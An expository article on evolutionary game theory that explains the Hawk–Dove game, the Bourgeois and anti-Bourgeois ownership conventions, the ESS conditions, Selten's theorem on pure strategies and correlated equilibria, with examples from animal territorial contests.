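# Ownership Conventions in Evolutionary Game Theory: The Bourgeois Strategy and Respect for Possession

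## The Hawk–Dove game and contests over something already held

Evolutionary game theory studies behaviour whose success depends on what the rest of a population does. Ownership was among the first problems biologists used it to study. In many species, a territory, mate or nest site already has a holder when a competitor arrives, and the competitor usually leaves after a brief encounter or never challenges at all. Models from the 1970s showed that this deference can be stable in a population. Biologists named the rule the Bourgeois strategy, under which an animal fights to keep what it holds but gives way when another is the holder. People have since used the same models in arguments about human property. The models are also abstract enough to be used to ask whether artificial agents with different goals would come to respect one another's holdings.

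The speckled wood butterfly became the field's standard example. On a sunny day, a male perches in a patch of light on the woodland floor and waits for females. The patch moves with the sun, some 20 or 30 metres in a day, and the male follows it. If another male flies in, the two circle each other for a few seconds and the newcomer leaves. Nick Davies, the zoologist who watched these encounters near Oxford in the summer of 1976, told Sridhar (2018), in *Revisiting Davies 1978*, that the intruder "almost seemed apologetic". Yet the patch the newcomer gives up is valuable. Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007), in *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, let virgin females in a large enclosure choose between a male that held the only sunlit patch and a male that did not. The holder mated about twice as often.

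Biologists call this pattern the prior-residence effect: the individual that arrived first tends to win or to go unchallenged. In *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006) list reports of it in animals from sea urchins to mammals. It occurs even between animals that can barely hurt each other. For *Buzzing boundaries* (2025), Matheson, Turchen and colleagues staged contests over the tip of a birch leaf between newly hatched caterpillars no more than 2 millimetres long. Residents kept the tip in 71% of confrontations. The caterpillars drummed and scraped on the leaf a great deal but never bit or pushed each other. Residence is rarely the only influence on who wins. *Male scent-marks predict fitness via socio-spatial dominance, but not female choice* analyses 544 contests between male lizards. Males settled at the site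 were three times more likely to win, while a raised-body display multiplied the odds of winning by 18.

The holder usually wins, although arriving first does not in itself make an animal stronger. A newcomer of equal strength that retreats therefore seems to give up an even chance at the prize. Whether people or machines would also defer to the holder depends on why the holder wins, and the competing explanations are hard to tell apart without a model of what a fight is worth.

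### Restrained fighting and stable strategies

The Hawk–Dove model grew out of the question of why animals of the same species so rarely fight to kill, which Maynard Smith and Price (1973) took up in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs. The horns of the Arabian oryx point so far backwards that two males must kneel to fight with them. The accepted explanation was that unrestrained fighting would endanger the species. Maynard Smith and Price objected that this explanation relies on selection between groups, which works only in rather special circumstances. If restrained individuals left fewer offspring than reckless ones, reckless fighters would spread through a restrained population even if this harmed the species. For restraint to persist, it therefore had to benefit the individual.

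Their test for whether it does is the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), a strategy that, once nearly everyone uses it, does better than any rare alternative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory*, Maynard Smith credited Price with the idea, having been prompted by Price's unpublished manuscript on fighting.

The exact definition has two conditions. Write E(S, T) for the average payoff to an individual that plays S against an opponent that plays T. Then S is an ESS if, for every alternative T, one of these holds:

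- E(S, S) > E(T, S); or
- E(S, S) = E(T, S) and E(S, T) > E(T, T).

In a population where a small share ε plays T and the rest play S, an S-player earns (1 − ε)E(S, S) + εE(S, T) on average, and a T-player earns (1 − ε)E(T, S) + εE(T, T). When ε is tiny, almost every opponent plays S, so the strategy with the higher payoff against S earns more. The first condition compares these payoffs. If they are equal, the strategy with the higher payoff against T earns more.

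The ESS is closely related to the strict Nash equilibrium from economics, a set of strategies from which anyone who deviates alone does strictly worse. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, anyone who deviates alone does no better. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evolutionary Game Theory* explains that if both players using S is a strict Nash equilibrium, then S meets the first condition and is an ESS. Every ESS is a Nash equilibrium when played against itself, but not necessarily a strict one.

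Maynard Smith and Price applied the idea in a computer simulation. They ran 2,000 contests for each pairing of five strategies, including Hawk, which always used dangerous tactics; Mouse, which never used them and fled if its opponent did; and Retaliator, which used them only in reply. A win added 60 points and a serious injury subtracted 100. In a population of Hawks, a Hawk averaged −19.5 and a Mouse +19.5, so a population of Hawks could not last. In a population of Retaliators, no strategy averaged more than Retaliator's own 29.0, and they concluded that Retaliator was an ESS.

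Retaliator narrowly fails the conditions for evolutionary stability by the paper's own figures. A Mouse among Retaliators averaged 29.0, the same as a Retaliator, so the comparison moves to the second condition. The two strategies tie there too, because each earned 29.0 against a Mouse. The pairwise payoffs would therefore not stop Mice from drifting into the population. Leimar and McNamara (2023) report in *Game theory in biology* that critics questioned the numerical result soon after publication. They also point out that the original paper does not contain the two-strategy Hawk–Dove game for which people often cite it.

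### Payoffs and the mixed equilibrium

That simpler game appears, with the labels "escalate" and "display", in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (1976), by Maynard Smith and Parker. Two contestants meet over a prize worth V. Each either escalates (Hawk) or gives way if the other escalates (Dove). Losing an escalated fight costs C. The payoffs to the contestant named on the left are:

| | Against Hawk | Against Dove |
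|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (V − C)/2 | V |
| **Dove** | 0 | V/2 |

Two Hawks fight, and each has an even chance of gaining V or losing C. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk takes the whole prize and the Dove leaves unhurt but with nothing. Two Doves settle the contest with no loss to either, and each gets the prize half the time.

V and C are both differences in expected offspring. V is the difference between winning the resource and leaving without it, so it depends on what else is available. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) measures the value of a territory to a bird against the breeding success it could expect in the next-best habitat. C is the difference between losing a fight and retreating from it (Grafen 1987, *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*). An animal with poor prospects after a retreat therefore has a low C, even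 if the fight may kill it.

Dove is never an ESS, because a lone Hawk among Doves earns V while the Doves earn V/2. Hawk is an ESS if V is greater than C, because a Hawk among Hawks then earns more than the zero a Dove would get. Newly emerged honeybee queens are an extreme case. At most one can inherit the colony, and a loser has no later chance to breed. Leimar and McNamara note that the queens fight to the death.

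The interesting case is V below C. Among Hawks it then pays to be a Dove, and among Doves it pays to be a Hawk, so neither can take over completely. Suppose a share p of the population plays Hawk. The average payoffs are

Hawk: p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V

Dove: (1 − p)V/2

At equilibrium the two payoffs must be equal, or the strategy with the higher payoff would spread. The Hawk payoff minus the Dove payoff is (V − pC)/2, which is zero when p = V/C. The population may consist of fixed Hawks and fixed Doves in that proportion, or of individuals who each play Hawk with that probability.

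The equilibrium is also stable. Every strategy earns the same against a population that plays Hawk with probability p = V/C, so stability depends on the second ESS condition. Against a mutant that plays Hawk with a different probability q, the resident strategy earns C(p − q)²/2 more than the mutant earns against its own kind. This difference is always positive, so the mutant cannot spread.

If V = 4 and C = 10, the stable share of Hawks is 40%. A Hawk earns 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4 = 1.2 on average, and a Dove earns 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. If every contest ended without a fight, the average payoff would be V/2 = 2. Fights lower it by 0.8, because two Hawks meet in 16% of contests and one of them loses 10. The average loss is therefore 1.6 per contest, or 0.8 per contestant.

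So selection between individuals produces some restraint in this game, but it wastes two-fifths of the value available. Everyone would do better in a population of Doves, but a Hawk in that population would do even better, collecting 4 from every contest.

### Owner and intruder

Maynard Smith observed that a population of rational players would agree to toss a coin and let the loser retreat at once. In the example, each would then average the full 2. Animals cannot make such an agreement, but there may be some visible difference between the two contestants. Maynard Smith showed that such a difference can settle the contest as the coin would, even if it has no bearing on who would win a fight.

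Order of arrival is a difference of this sort. It gives the contest two roles, an owner who already holds the resource and an intruder who arrives later. A strategy must then specify what to do in each role, which allows new strategies such as playing Hawk as owner and Dove as intruder. Maynard Smith and Parker assume that the genes behind a strategy do not determine who gets which role, so the same individual may be owner in one contest and intruder in the next. They also begin with the case in which both contestants know their roles for certain; two animals that play Hawk as owner will fight if each believes it is the owner.

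Much of the later dispute is about whether a difference between contestants matters to the fight itself. In a correlated asymmetry, the difference goes with fighting ability or with the value of the prize. Fighting ability, which biologists call resource-holding power or potential (RHP), is the capacity to win an escalated fight. Size and weapons contribute to it, and a favourable position can too. The value of the prize may also differ, since an owner that has explored a territory, built a nest and settled its boundaries with the neighbours loses more by leaving than an intruder does.

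An uncorrelated asymmetry is a difference that both contestants can see but that affects neither fighting ability nor the value of the prize. Maynard Smith and Parker declined to give an example because hardly any real difference has no effect at all. They needed the concept to argue that if such a difference can settle contests, ownership might also settle them, even when the owner's advantage is too small to explain the outcome.

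A rule based on a pure label is a convention, meaning a pattern of behaviour that each individual follows because the others do, though another pattern could have worked. Driving on the left is an example. Kokko and colleagues point out that animals could settle contests equally well if whichever contestant faced the sun gave way. The logic of a label also gives no reason to favour the owner over the intruder, so a convention in which intruders always win is one of the difficulties that any account of ownership must address.

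In the Hawk–Dove game, an owner is whoever holds the resource at the moment, so a result about owners is primarily a result about possession. Possession is physical control of a thing, whereas property is a claim to it that others recognise and that can outlast control. A coat left in a cloakroom, for example, still belongs to the person who hung it there. Biologists often use "property" for both; *Privatization and property in biology* counts territories, nests and stores of food as property.

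### Three explanations

Biologists have offered three explanations of why owners usually win, and they have different consequences for agents of other kinds.

On the convention view, possession settles the contest as a coin toss could. Owners fight and intruders retreat, and each does best to follow this rule as long as the other does. Maynard Smith (1989), in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, accepted that a resource is sometimes worth more to its owner, but thought the difference usually irrelevant because ownership would settle the contest without it. If that is right, any agents who can see who holds what might arrive at the same rule, though they might equally arrive at a different one.

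On the advantage view, owners win because they are better fighters or have more to lose. Grafen argued that superior fighting ability explains why owners win where territories last a long time and vacancies are rare, and Leimar and McNamara think that ability or motivation is probably the main explanation overall. If so, other agents would receive deference only to the extent that they had such an advantage, and a holder with no edge in strength or stake could expect a challenge.

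In the population-feedback view, V and C vary with how the population behaves. Where everyone fights, a winner soon faces the next challenger, so a territory is worth less. Deaths in fights also open vacancies and leave fewer competitors for them, which makes waiting a better option for a floater (an adult without a territory). Kokko and colleagues built these effects into a model and found that at least partial respect for owners can evolve in a population that starts with none, even if owners and intruders fight equally well. The result depends on death rates and on how quickly floaters come across new territories. Agents that never die, or that have no vacancies to wait for, would not face the same pressures.

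## The convention view: possession as a cue that settles contests

In 1974, Maynard Smith proved that an irrelevant difference can settle a contest, using a model in which neither animal gets hurt. Two animals display at each other until one leaves, and both lose time and energy for as long as the contest lasts. If nothing distinguishes them, the stable outcome is for each to persist for a random period, and on average the time and energy lost cancel out the benefit of winning.

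Now suppose that in each contest one animal sees a label A and the other sees a label B, and that every animal sees each label equally often. A population could follow the rule of leaving at once on seeing B and staying on seeing A, even if staying would reduce the animal's fitness by more than the prize's value, V. Its members win half their contests and lose no fitness, because the animal that sees B always leaves at once. An animal that ignores the label also wins whenever its opponent sees B. But when its opponent sees A, it must either give up after a wasted effort or lose more than V in fitness to win.

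Geoff Parker had watched male dung flies struggle over females and thought that contestants gauged each other's strength and stake in the prize. Grodwohl and Parker (2023), in *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, recall that Maynard Smith refereed Parker's paper on this idea and investigated uncorrelated asymmetries instead. Their papers appeared in the same journal issue, and in 1976 they published a joint analysis that included the Hawk–Dove game.

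When V is below C, a contestant's best move is the opposite of its opponent's, so predicting the opponent's move is very useful. If everyone else fights as owner and retreats as intruder, a contestant can predict that move from the roles, even if the roles give no information about strength. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, in which players condition their moves on a shared signal and none gains by ignoring it.

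### Payoffs in a Bourgeois population

In a population where everyone plays Bourgeois (Hawk as owner, Dove as intruder), a newcomer meets a Dove when it is the owner and a Hawk when it is the intruder. If it is in each role half the time, its average payoff is the mean of its payoffs in the two roles. The newcomer might play anti-Bourgeois (called the paradoxical strategy in older papers), which is Dove as owner and Hawk as intruder.

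| Strategy | As owner, facing Dove | As intruder, facing Hawk | Average | If V = 4, C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bourgeois** | V | 0 | V/2 | 2 |
| **Hawk** | V | (V − C)/2 | 3V/4 − C/4 | 0.5 |
| **Dove** | V/2 | 0 | V/4 | 1 |
| **Anti-Bourgeois** | V/2 | (V − C)/2 | V/2 − C/4 | −0.5 |

Against a Bourgeois opponent, Bourgeois earns V/4 more than Dove, C/4 more than anti-Bourgeois, and (C − V)/4 more than Hawk. The last difference is positive only if V is below C. When it is, Bourgeois does strictly better than all three alternatives, so it meets the first condition for an ESS. Strategies that choose at random cannot beat it, because their payoffs are averages of those in the table.

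The mixed equilibrium of the simple Hawk–Dove game also stops being stable once players can see their roles. In the example, members of a population that plays Hawk 40% of the time average 1.2. A rare Bourgeois mutant earns the same 1.2 against them, so the second ESS condition applies. Against a Bourgeois opponent, another Bourgeois earns 2, while a member of the old population earns only 0.8, so the mutants spread. The economist Reinhard Selten proved more generally that no stable rule for two distinct roles can be mixed. Once Bourgeois has taken over, there are no fights, and everyone averages 2, the same as if a coin toss settled each contest.

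The convention fails when the prize is worth more than the cost of losing a fight (V > C), because an intruder then expects to gain from fighting even an owner that is certain to fight back. With V = 4 and C = 2, a Hawk in a Bourgeois population earns an average of 2.5 per contest, while the residents earn 2. Hawks spread until everyone is a Hawk, and the average payoff falls to 1. They would all do better if everyone respected owners, but none can gain by being the only one to do so.

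In the 2023 history, Parker accepts the proof for Hawk–Dove contests but thinks the result is unlikely in nature. Parker and Dan Rubenstein had earlier argued that an irrelevant difference cannot settle the display contests of the 1974 model if the contestants can accurately assess their payoffs.

### The opposite rule is equally stable

Maynard Smith and Parker wrote the two roles as A and B, and nothing in their algebra depends on which letter stands for the owner. In an anti-Bourgeois population, a newcomer meets a Hawk when it is the owner and a Dove when it is the intruder. Its average payoffs are:

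- anti-Bourgeois: (0 + V)/2 = V/2
- Hawk: [(V − C)/2 + V]/2 = 3V/4 − C/4
- Dove: (0 + V/2)/2 = V/4
- Bourgeois: [(V − C)/2 + V/2]/2 = V/2 − C/4

These are the same four numbers, with Bourgeois and anti-Bourgeois exchanged. Anti-Bourgeois is therefore stable whenever V is below C. Owners give up the resource to any intruder, so a population that follows this strategy also averages V/2 without fighting.

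Although each rule works well on its own, they work badly together. When a Bourgeois owner meets an anti-Bourgeois intruder, both fight. With the roles reversed, both play Dove. Each player thus has a one-in-four chance of losing a fight, which takes C/4 off its average. If a share x of the population is Bourgeois and the rest is anti-Bourgeois, the averages are

Bourgeois: V/2 − (1 − x)C/4

anti-Bourgeois: V/2 − xC/4

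Bourgeois earns (2x − 1)C/4 more than anti-Bourgeois, where x is the proportion of Bourgeois in the population, so the more common type always does better and eventually takes over. With the V and C used in the table, Bourgeois earns 1 and anti-Bourgeois 0.5 when 60% of the population is Bourgeois. At 40%, the payoffs are reversed. An even split is an unstable equilibrium. *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks* (2018) notes that the two rules evolve equally often if individuals mix freely and the payoffs are symmetric.

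Presentations of the model often leave out anti-Bourgeois, which hides this symmetry. A teaching slide from the University of Maryland, for example, compares only Hawk, Dove and Bourgeois, and gives Bourgeois as the ESS when V is below C. That is correct for those three strategies, but Maynard Smith and Parker warned that a strategy is stable only relative to a specified set of alternatives, and adding anti-Bourgeois produces a second ESS.

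Anti-Bourgeois can remain stable even when owners have a modest advantage in fights. Maynard Smith and Parker worked out the conditions for a contest between a larger and a smaller animal, and the same algebra applies to an owner that wins a share w of its fights. Bourgeois is then stable if C/V is greater than (1 − w)/w, and anti-Bourgeois if C/V is greater than w/(1 − w). With V = 4 and C = 10, anti-Bourgeois remains stable until owners win more than five fights in seven. Even an owner that would win 70% of its fights could belong to a population in which owners always give way, though its advantage might make that population less likely to arise. This is good support for the convention view because a small difference in strength need not determine who wins without a fight.

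### What the derivation assumes

The calculation depends on several simplifications, some more harmless than others.

The classical model assumes that both contestants know their roles without error. If each misjudges its own role one time in twenty, just under 5% of contests in a Bourgeois population become fights, because a true owner meets an intruder that mistakes itself for the owner. Maynard Smith and Parker distinguished such errors in reading a cue from the cue's being a poor predictor of who would win a fight. If two rams can see exactly whose horns are longer, horn length can settle their contest even if it has little to do with who would win. If they cannot tell, both may escalate. In *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited*, Mesterton-Gibbons, Karabiyik and Sherratt (2014) treat perfect recognition as one of the classical model's biologically unrealistic assumptions, and suspect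 that leaving out such details is why the model cannot account for the rarity of anti-Bourgeois.

The model assumes that each player is owner as often as intruder, but the best strategy does not depend on this. In a Bourgeois population, a player does best to fight whenever it is the owner and, if V is below C, to retreat whenever it is the intruder, however often it has each role. Yee (2018), in *Ownership and Trade from Evolutionary Games*, shows this with a strategy called Possessor, which is the same as Bourgeois. Yee lets each player be the owner in a fraction f of its encounters. Possessor then earns (1 − f)(C − V)/2 more than Hawk and fV/2 more than Dove, so it is stable for any f between 0 and 1, including the 0.2 that Yee's formula gives when there is one plot of land for every four people.

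In the model, V and C are fixed, whatever the rest of the population does. Grafen saw this as the weak point of the argument, because general respect for owners would change both. The model also does not follow players from one contest to the next. *Replicator dynamics for the game theoretic selection models based on state* (2019) points out that it ignores role changes, such as when an intruder wins a territory and becomes its owner.

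Every contest in the model is between two individuals, with no third party taking sides and no group of intruders arriving together. The two have no history with each other, so Maynard Smith and Parker did not count as evidence territorial neighbours that retreat from each other's ground or low-ranking animals that give way to high-ranking ones. These animals have probably learned from earlier encounters with the same opponent.

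The Hawk–Dove game also assumes that both contestants choose their moves at once. Berger and De Silva (2021), in *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information*, analyse a game in which a passer-by first decides whether to take something and the owner then decides whether to fight. Once the thing is taken, fighting leaves the owner worse off than letting it go, so in a single encounter the threat to fight is not credible. Even if everybody respected owners, selection would not maintain the owners' readiness to fight, because nobody would test it. Owners who yield could accumulate by chance, and then takers could spread. In the Hawk–Dove game the readiness to fight does not erode this way, because an owner that plays Dove loses the resource to a Dove intruder half the time. Deterrence could often evolve in Berger and De Silva's model, however, if passers-by could give up a little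 payoff to find out how an owner had reacted to the last attempt.

### From possession to trade

Yee also considers two contestants who value the resource differently, one at V and the other at a smaller amount v. Each is equally likely to be the owner. A new strategy, Trader, behaves like a Possessor except when two Traders meet and the intruder values the resource more. The intruder then buys it at a price between v and V.

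Suppose the high valuation V is 6, the low valuation v is 2, the price is 4, and each player is the owner half the time. A Possessor gets 6 or 2 as owner, depending on its valuation, and nothing as intruder, for an average of 2. In a population of Traders, a Trader gets 6 as an owner with the high valuation, 4 as an owner who sells, 2 as an intruder who buys and nothing as an intruder with the low valuation, for an average of 3. Rare Traders do as well as Possessors when they meet Possessors and better when they meet each other, so they spread. If fights are harmful enough, Trader is the only stable strategy that does not randomise. If fights do little harm, Hawk takes over. At intermediate levels of harm, either Trader or Hawk can persist once it is common.

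Traders must be able to recognise one another, and both must carry out the deal. Yee suggests that animals rarely trade with strangers because they have no money and cannot keep track of debts. Even with trade, the Bourgeois and anti-Bourgeois rules give the same average payoff. In an anti-Bourgeois population, an owner with the high valuation could pay the intruder 4 to leave, and the average would again be 3.

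### What the view predicts and what it leaves open

If possession is purely a cue, the winner should change when the same two animals swap roles. Maynard Smith and Parker found such a case in Hans Kummer's work on hamadryas baboons, whose males keep permanent possession of one or more females. Kummer put a male and an unfamiliar female together for 15 minutes while a second male watched. Once let in, the second male avoided conflict and left the female with the first. Kummer later repeated the experiment with another female and the males' roles reversed, and again the first arrival kept her. One male being stronger cannot explain both results. Maynard Smith and Parker conceded that the first male might have had slightly more at stake because he had already put effort into winning the female over.

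The view also predicts a serious fight when each contestant has reason to think it is the owner. Larry Gilbert tested this in California with swallowtail butterflies, whose males wait on hilltops for females. He let two males occupy the same hilltop on alternate days, keeping the other in darkness each time. After two weeks he released both on the same day, and they had a long and damaging fight. The evidence is thin, although the experiment became a favourite illustration. Maynard Smith and Parker knew of it only from Gilbert personally, and Yee reports that Gilbert never published it because a virus killed the caterpillars before the study was complete. The result would also make sense if each male had come to value the hilltop more over the two weeks.

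That ambiguity affects most observations of owners winning. In 1989, Maynard Smith suspected that field biologists cited the 1976 paper so often because they wanted to prove it wrong. They had worked hard to show that a resource is worth more to its owner. In the model, contests can be settled without such a difference, but the difference could still be why owners win in a particular species.

The model also doesn't determine which cue animals use. They could let the older contestant win, or the larger, or the one that saw the other first. In his 1974 paper, Maynard Smith mentions young jumping spiders that appear to use the last of these cues. The spider that notices the other first advances, and the other retreats. Herrmann and Skyrms, in *Invention and Evolution of Correlated Conventions*, treat the choice of cue as an unsolved puzzle, since any asymmetry works as well as any other, and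 argue that solving it requires an account of how populations invent conventions. Possession has the practical advantage of being present in every contest over something already held, but a population that used this cue could still favour either the owner or the intruder.

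## Selten's theorem: why a stable rule for two roles cannot be mixed

Bourgeois and anti-Bourgeois are both pure strategies, meaning that they prescribe a fixed action for each role. A mixed strategy leaves the action to chance in at least one role. For instance, an animal might fight nine times in ten as owner and three times in ten as intruder. Selten proved that no mixed strategy can be an ESS if the two contestants always have different roles. He circulated the proof as a working paper, *A note on evolutionarily stable strategies in asymmetric animal conflicts* (1978), and the *Journal of Theoretical Biology* published it in 1980.

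### The condition on roles

In the abstract to a 1988 reprint, Selten calls this requirement "information asymmetry" and notes that it holds whenever two opponents always have different roles. A role is whatever an animal knows about its own position when it chooses, for example that it arrived second. Neither contestant needs complete information about the other's role.

Mantis shrimps live in cavities and fight over them. A shrimp that has just moulted would lose a fight, but it may still lean out of its cavity and raise its front limbs in threat. *The Dynamics of Asymmetric Games* (Gaunersdorfer, Hofbauer and Sigmund, 1989) models this bluff, assuming that the intruder cannot tell whether the owner has just moulted. The theorem still applies, because an intruder never meets another intruder.

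Selten's theorem excludes a mixed ESS but does not guarantee a pure one, and for some payoffs the model has no ESS. If vulnerable owners usually bluff, intruders do better to attack. Once intruders attack, vulnerable owners do better to flee. Any owner that still threatens is then strong, so intruders do better to withdraw, and bluffing pays again. The proportions cycle indefinitely.

Nor does the theorem require an uncorrelated asymmetry. It holds equally if owners are stronger than intruders or have more to lose.

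### The proof

Geritz (2011), in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, sets out a short proof for two roles that each individual occupies half the time. Let (x, y) be the strategy of playing x as owner and y as intruder, where x and y may be single actions or random mixtures. Write A(x, y) for the owner's payoff when the owner plays x and the intruder plays y, and B(x, y) for the intruder's payoff in the same contest. In a population that plays (x, y), an individual that plays (x′, y′) earns on average

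½A(x′, y) + ½B(x, y′)

Suppose (x, y) is an ESS, but an intruder could do at least as well against x by playing some other y′.

1. Take a mutant (x, y′), which differs from the residents only when it is the intruder. Against residents, it earns ½A(x, y) + ½B(x, y′), while a resident earns ½A(x, y) + ½B(x, y).
2. If B(x, y′) were greater than B(x, y), the mutant would earn more than the residents and (x, y) would not be an ESS. The two must therefore be equal.
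3. Because the payoffs against residents tie, the second ESS condition applies: a resident must earn more against a mutant than another mutant does. The resident earns ½A(x, y′) + ½B(x, y). The mutant earns ½A(x, y′) + ½B(x, y′).
4. The first terms are identical and the second terms are equal by step 2. The resident earns no more than the mutant, so (x, y) is not an ESS after all.

The same argument works for a mutant that differs only as owner. So in an ESS, any other action in either role earns strictly less, which makes the ESS a strict Nash equilibrium. A strict equilibrium must be pure. If a player randomises between two actions in equilibrium, both must earn the same, or it would do better to drop the worse one. Either action alone therefore does as well as the mixture, so the equilibrium is not strict. Geritz also proves the converse, that every strict equilibrium of the two-role game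 is an ESS.

Step 4 works because, as *Evolutionary games on graphs* explains, a mutant never plays against fellow mutants in its own role. In the original Hawk–Dove game, a mutant that fights too often sometimes meets another mutant and suffers from the extra fights. An intruder that fights too often meets only owners, and it harms resident and mutant owners alike, so the residents gain no relative advantage.

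### Hawk–Dove with visible roles

With V = 4 and C = 10, the population without roles settled at 40% Hawk. Suppose that residents keep to this mixture in both roles, and that a mutant plays Hawk with probability a as owner and b as intruder. As before, all strategies earn the same against the residents, so the second condition decides. Against a mutant opponent, another mutant earns more than a resident by

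−(C/2)(a − V/C)(b − V/C)

If the mutant ignores its role, a and b are equal and the expression is negative whenever they differ from V/C, which is why the mixture was stable before roles were visible. If the mutant changes its behaviour in only one role, one bracket is zero, so selection neither favours nor opposes it and its numbers can drift. If it fights more as owner and less as intruder, or the reverse, the expression is positive and the mutant spreads. Bourgeois, with a = 1 and b = 0, is one such mutant.

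Only four pure strategies remain to check. Dove in both roles is never a strict equilibrium, since a player in either role would gain by fighting. Hawk in both roles is strict only if V is greater than C. If V is less than C, Bourgeois and anti-Bourgeois are the only strict equilibria, and so the only ESSs. If V equals C, there is no ESS, because fighting and retreating both earn zero against a Hawk, so no rule is strict. Hawk would still be an ESS in that case if the players had no roles.

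The theorem assumes that animals know their roles, but learning them may carry a cost. Geritz considers an Assessor that bears this cost, then fights in one role and retreats in the other. With V = 4 and C = 10, Assessor is stable if the cost is below 1, because among Assessors it averages 2 minus the cost, while Dove, the best strategy that ignores roles, averages 1. If V is between C/2 and C, the best such strategy is Hawk, and the limit is (C − V)/4. Ownership is usually easy to see, so the cost of assessment matters more for a difference such as strength, which animals may have to judge through long displays.

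### How a population leaves the mixture

The ESS conditions describe what happens to a few mutants. Replicator dynamics follow the whole population, on the assumption that a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. Let s₁ be the share of owners that play Hawk and s₂ the share of intruders that do. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, give the equations for two roles:

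ds₁/dt = ½s₁(1 − s₁)(V − Cs₂)

ds₂/dt = ½s₂(1 − s₂)(V − Cs₁)

The population stays where it is if the share of Hawks is V/C, here 40%, among both owners and intruders. But this balance is a saddle point, which attracts the population from some directions and repels it in others. If owners and intruders both fight a little too often, both shares fall back towards 40%. If owners fight slightly more than 40% of the time and intruders slightly less, fighting becomes more worthwhile for owners and less so for intruders, so the gap widens. A population ends up Bourgeois if it starts with a larger share of Hawks among owners than among intruders, and anti-Bourgeois if the reverse is true. It settles at the mixture only if the two shares start exactly equal.

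These equations treat owners and intruders as separate populations, which suits predators and prey better than animals that change roles. Gaunersdorfer and colleagues therefore track four types of individual, one for each pure strategy, and let every individual play both roles at different times. Their model has a line of mixed equilibria, but each is a saddle, and almost every starting point leads to Bourgeois or anti-Bourgeois. They also add genetic recombination, which reshuffles the genes for the two roles. An animal's behaviour as owner then becomes statistically independent of its behaviour as intruder, and the model reduces to the two equations above.

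*Dynamical stability of evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games* (Dubey, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) compares several definitions of an ESS for two roles. Selten's definition and a similar one in Taylor's *Evolutionarily stable strategies with two types of player* allow only pure ESSs. A looser definition requires residents to outperform mutants in at least one role, and under some readings it allows mixtures. The Hawk–Dove mixture fails even this test, because mutants whose strategy is closer to Bourgeois do better than residents in both roles.

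Oprea and colleagues tested the dynamics on students, with a prize of 12 and a cost of 18, so the mixed equilibrium was two-thirds Hawk. In each of eight sessions, 10 or 12 students played 20 two-minute periods and could switch between two neutrally labelled actions at any moment. In half the periods, each student played against all the others. In the other half, the software divided them into two groups and matched each student only with the opposite group. The students did not know which arrangement they were playing under.

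In the undivided periods, the share of Hawks quickly settled near two-thirds. When the software divided the students into two groups, one became more hawkish and the other more dovish. By the end of a period, the gap between them reached about 60 percentage points, compared with 23 for the same groups when everyone played everyone. One or two players in the dovish group still played Hawk. A complete split would have given one group 15 points and the other only 3, so the losing group had good reason to resist it. The groups' partial separation despite this incentive is good evidence that the mixture is unstable. Owners and intruders who regularly change places would not face such lasting inequality.

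### Correlated equilibrium

The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974, and it lets us find the stable rules without describing any particular cue. A device draws a pair of recommended moves, one for each player, with probabilities that both players know, but each player sees only its own recommendation. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by disobeying while the other obeys. The equilibrium is strict if disobeying always lowers a player's expected payoff, and symmetric if exchanging the two players leaves the probabilities unchanged.

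Amir, Belkov and Evstigneev (2017), in *Correlated Equilibrium in a Nutshell*, classify the symmetric correlated equilibria of all symmetric games with two players and two strategies. In Hawk–Dove with V below C, the strict ones have to meet two conditions:

- a player told to play Hawk faces a Hawk with probability below V/C;
- a player told to play Dove faces a Hawk with probability above V/C.

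The 40% mixture is a correlated equilibrium, but not a strict one, because a player faces a Hawk with probability exactly 40% whether it is told to play Hawk or Dove, and at that probability the two choices have equal payoffs. In a Bourgeois population, the probability of facing a Hawk is 0 for a player told to play Hawk and 1 for a player told to play Dove.

Shmida and Peleg (1997), in *Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's*, connected this idea to Selten's model. They considered asymmetries that do not affect payoffs and showed that the frequencies of move pairs an ESS can produce are exactly the strict symmetric correlated equilibria of the game without roles. Biologists can therefore work out every possible stable payoff from the original payoff table. Any visible difference between animals can serve as the device that correlates their moves, as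 long as it gives them the right signals.

A pure rule can still lead to fights. In one example, each contestant has one of four labels, A, B, C or D, and sees only its own. Two opponents never share a label, and all pairs of labels are equally common. Everyone fights when labelled A or B and retreats when labelled C or D. With V = 4 and C = 10, this rule is an ESS because an A faces a Hawk a third of the time, below the 40% threshold, and a C faces one two-thirds of the time, above it. But A and B fight whenever they meet, which happens in one contest in six. The average payoff is about 1.17, slightly worse than the 1.2 of the original mixture. Possession avoids these fights because each contestant can infer the other's role from its own.

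Bourgeois and anti-Bourgeois correspond to the same correlated equilibrium. In both, one contestant plays Hawk and the other Dove, and each individual plays each part half the time. Shmida and Peleg's result identifies this pattern of moves, but neither it nor Selten's theorem determines whether the owner or the intruder plays Hawk.

### Where mixing can return

The proof fails if two contestants can occupy the same role, as when both believe they are the owner. Suppose half of an apparent owner's contests are against another apparent owner, and the rest are against intruders that retreat. With V = 4 and C = 10, always playing Hawk is no longer stable, and apparent owners settle on a mixed rule, playing Hawk 80% of the time. If fewer than 40% of an apparent owner's contests are against another apparent owner, it still does best to play Hawk every time. Models of mistaken ownership are also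 relevant to why anti-Bourgeois is rare.

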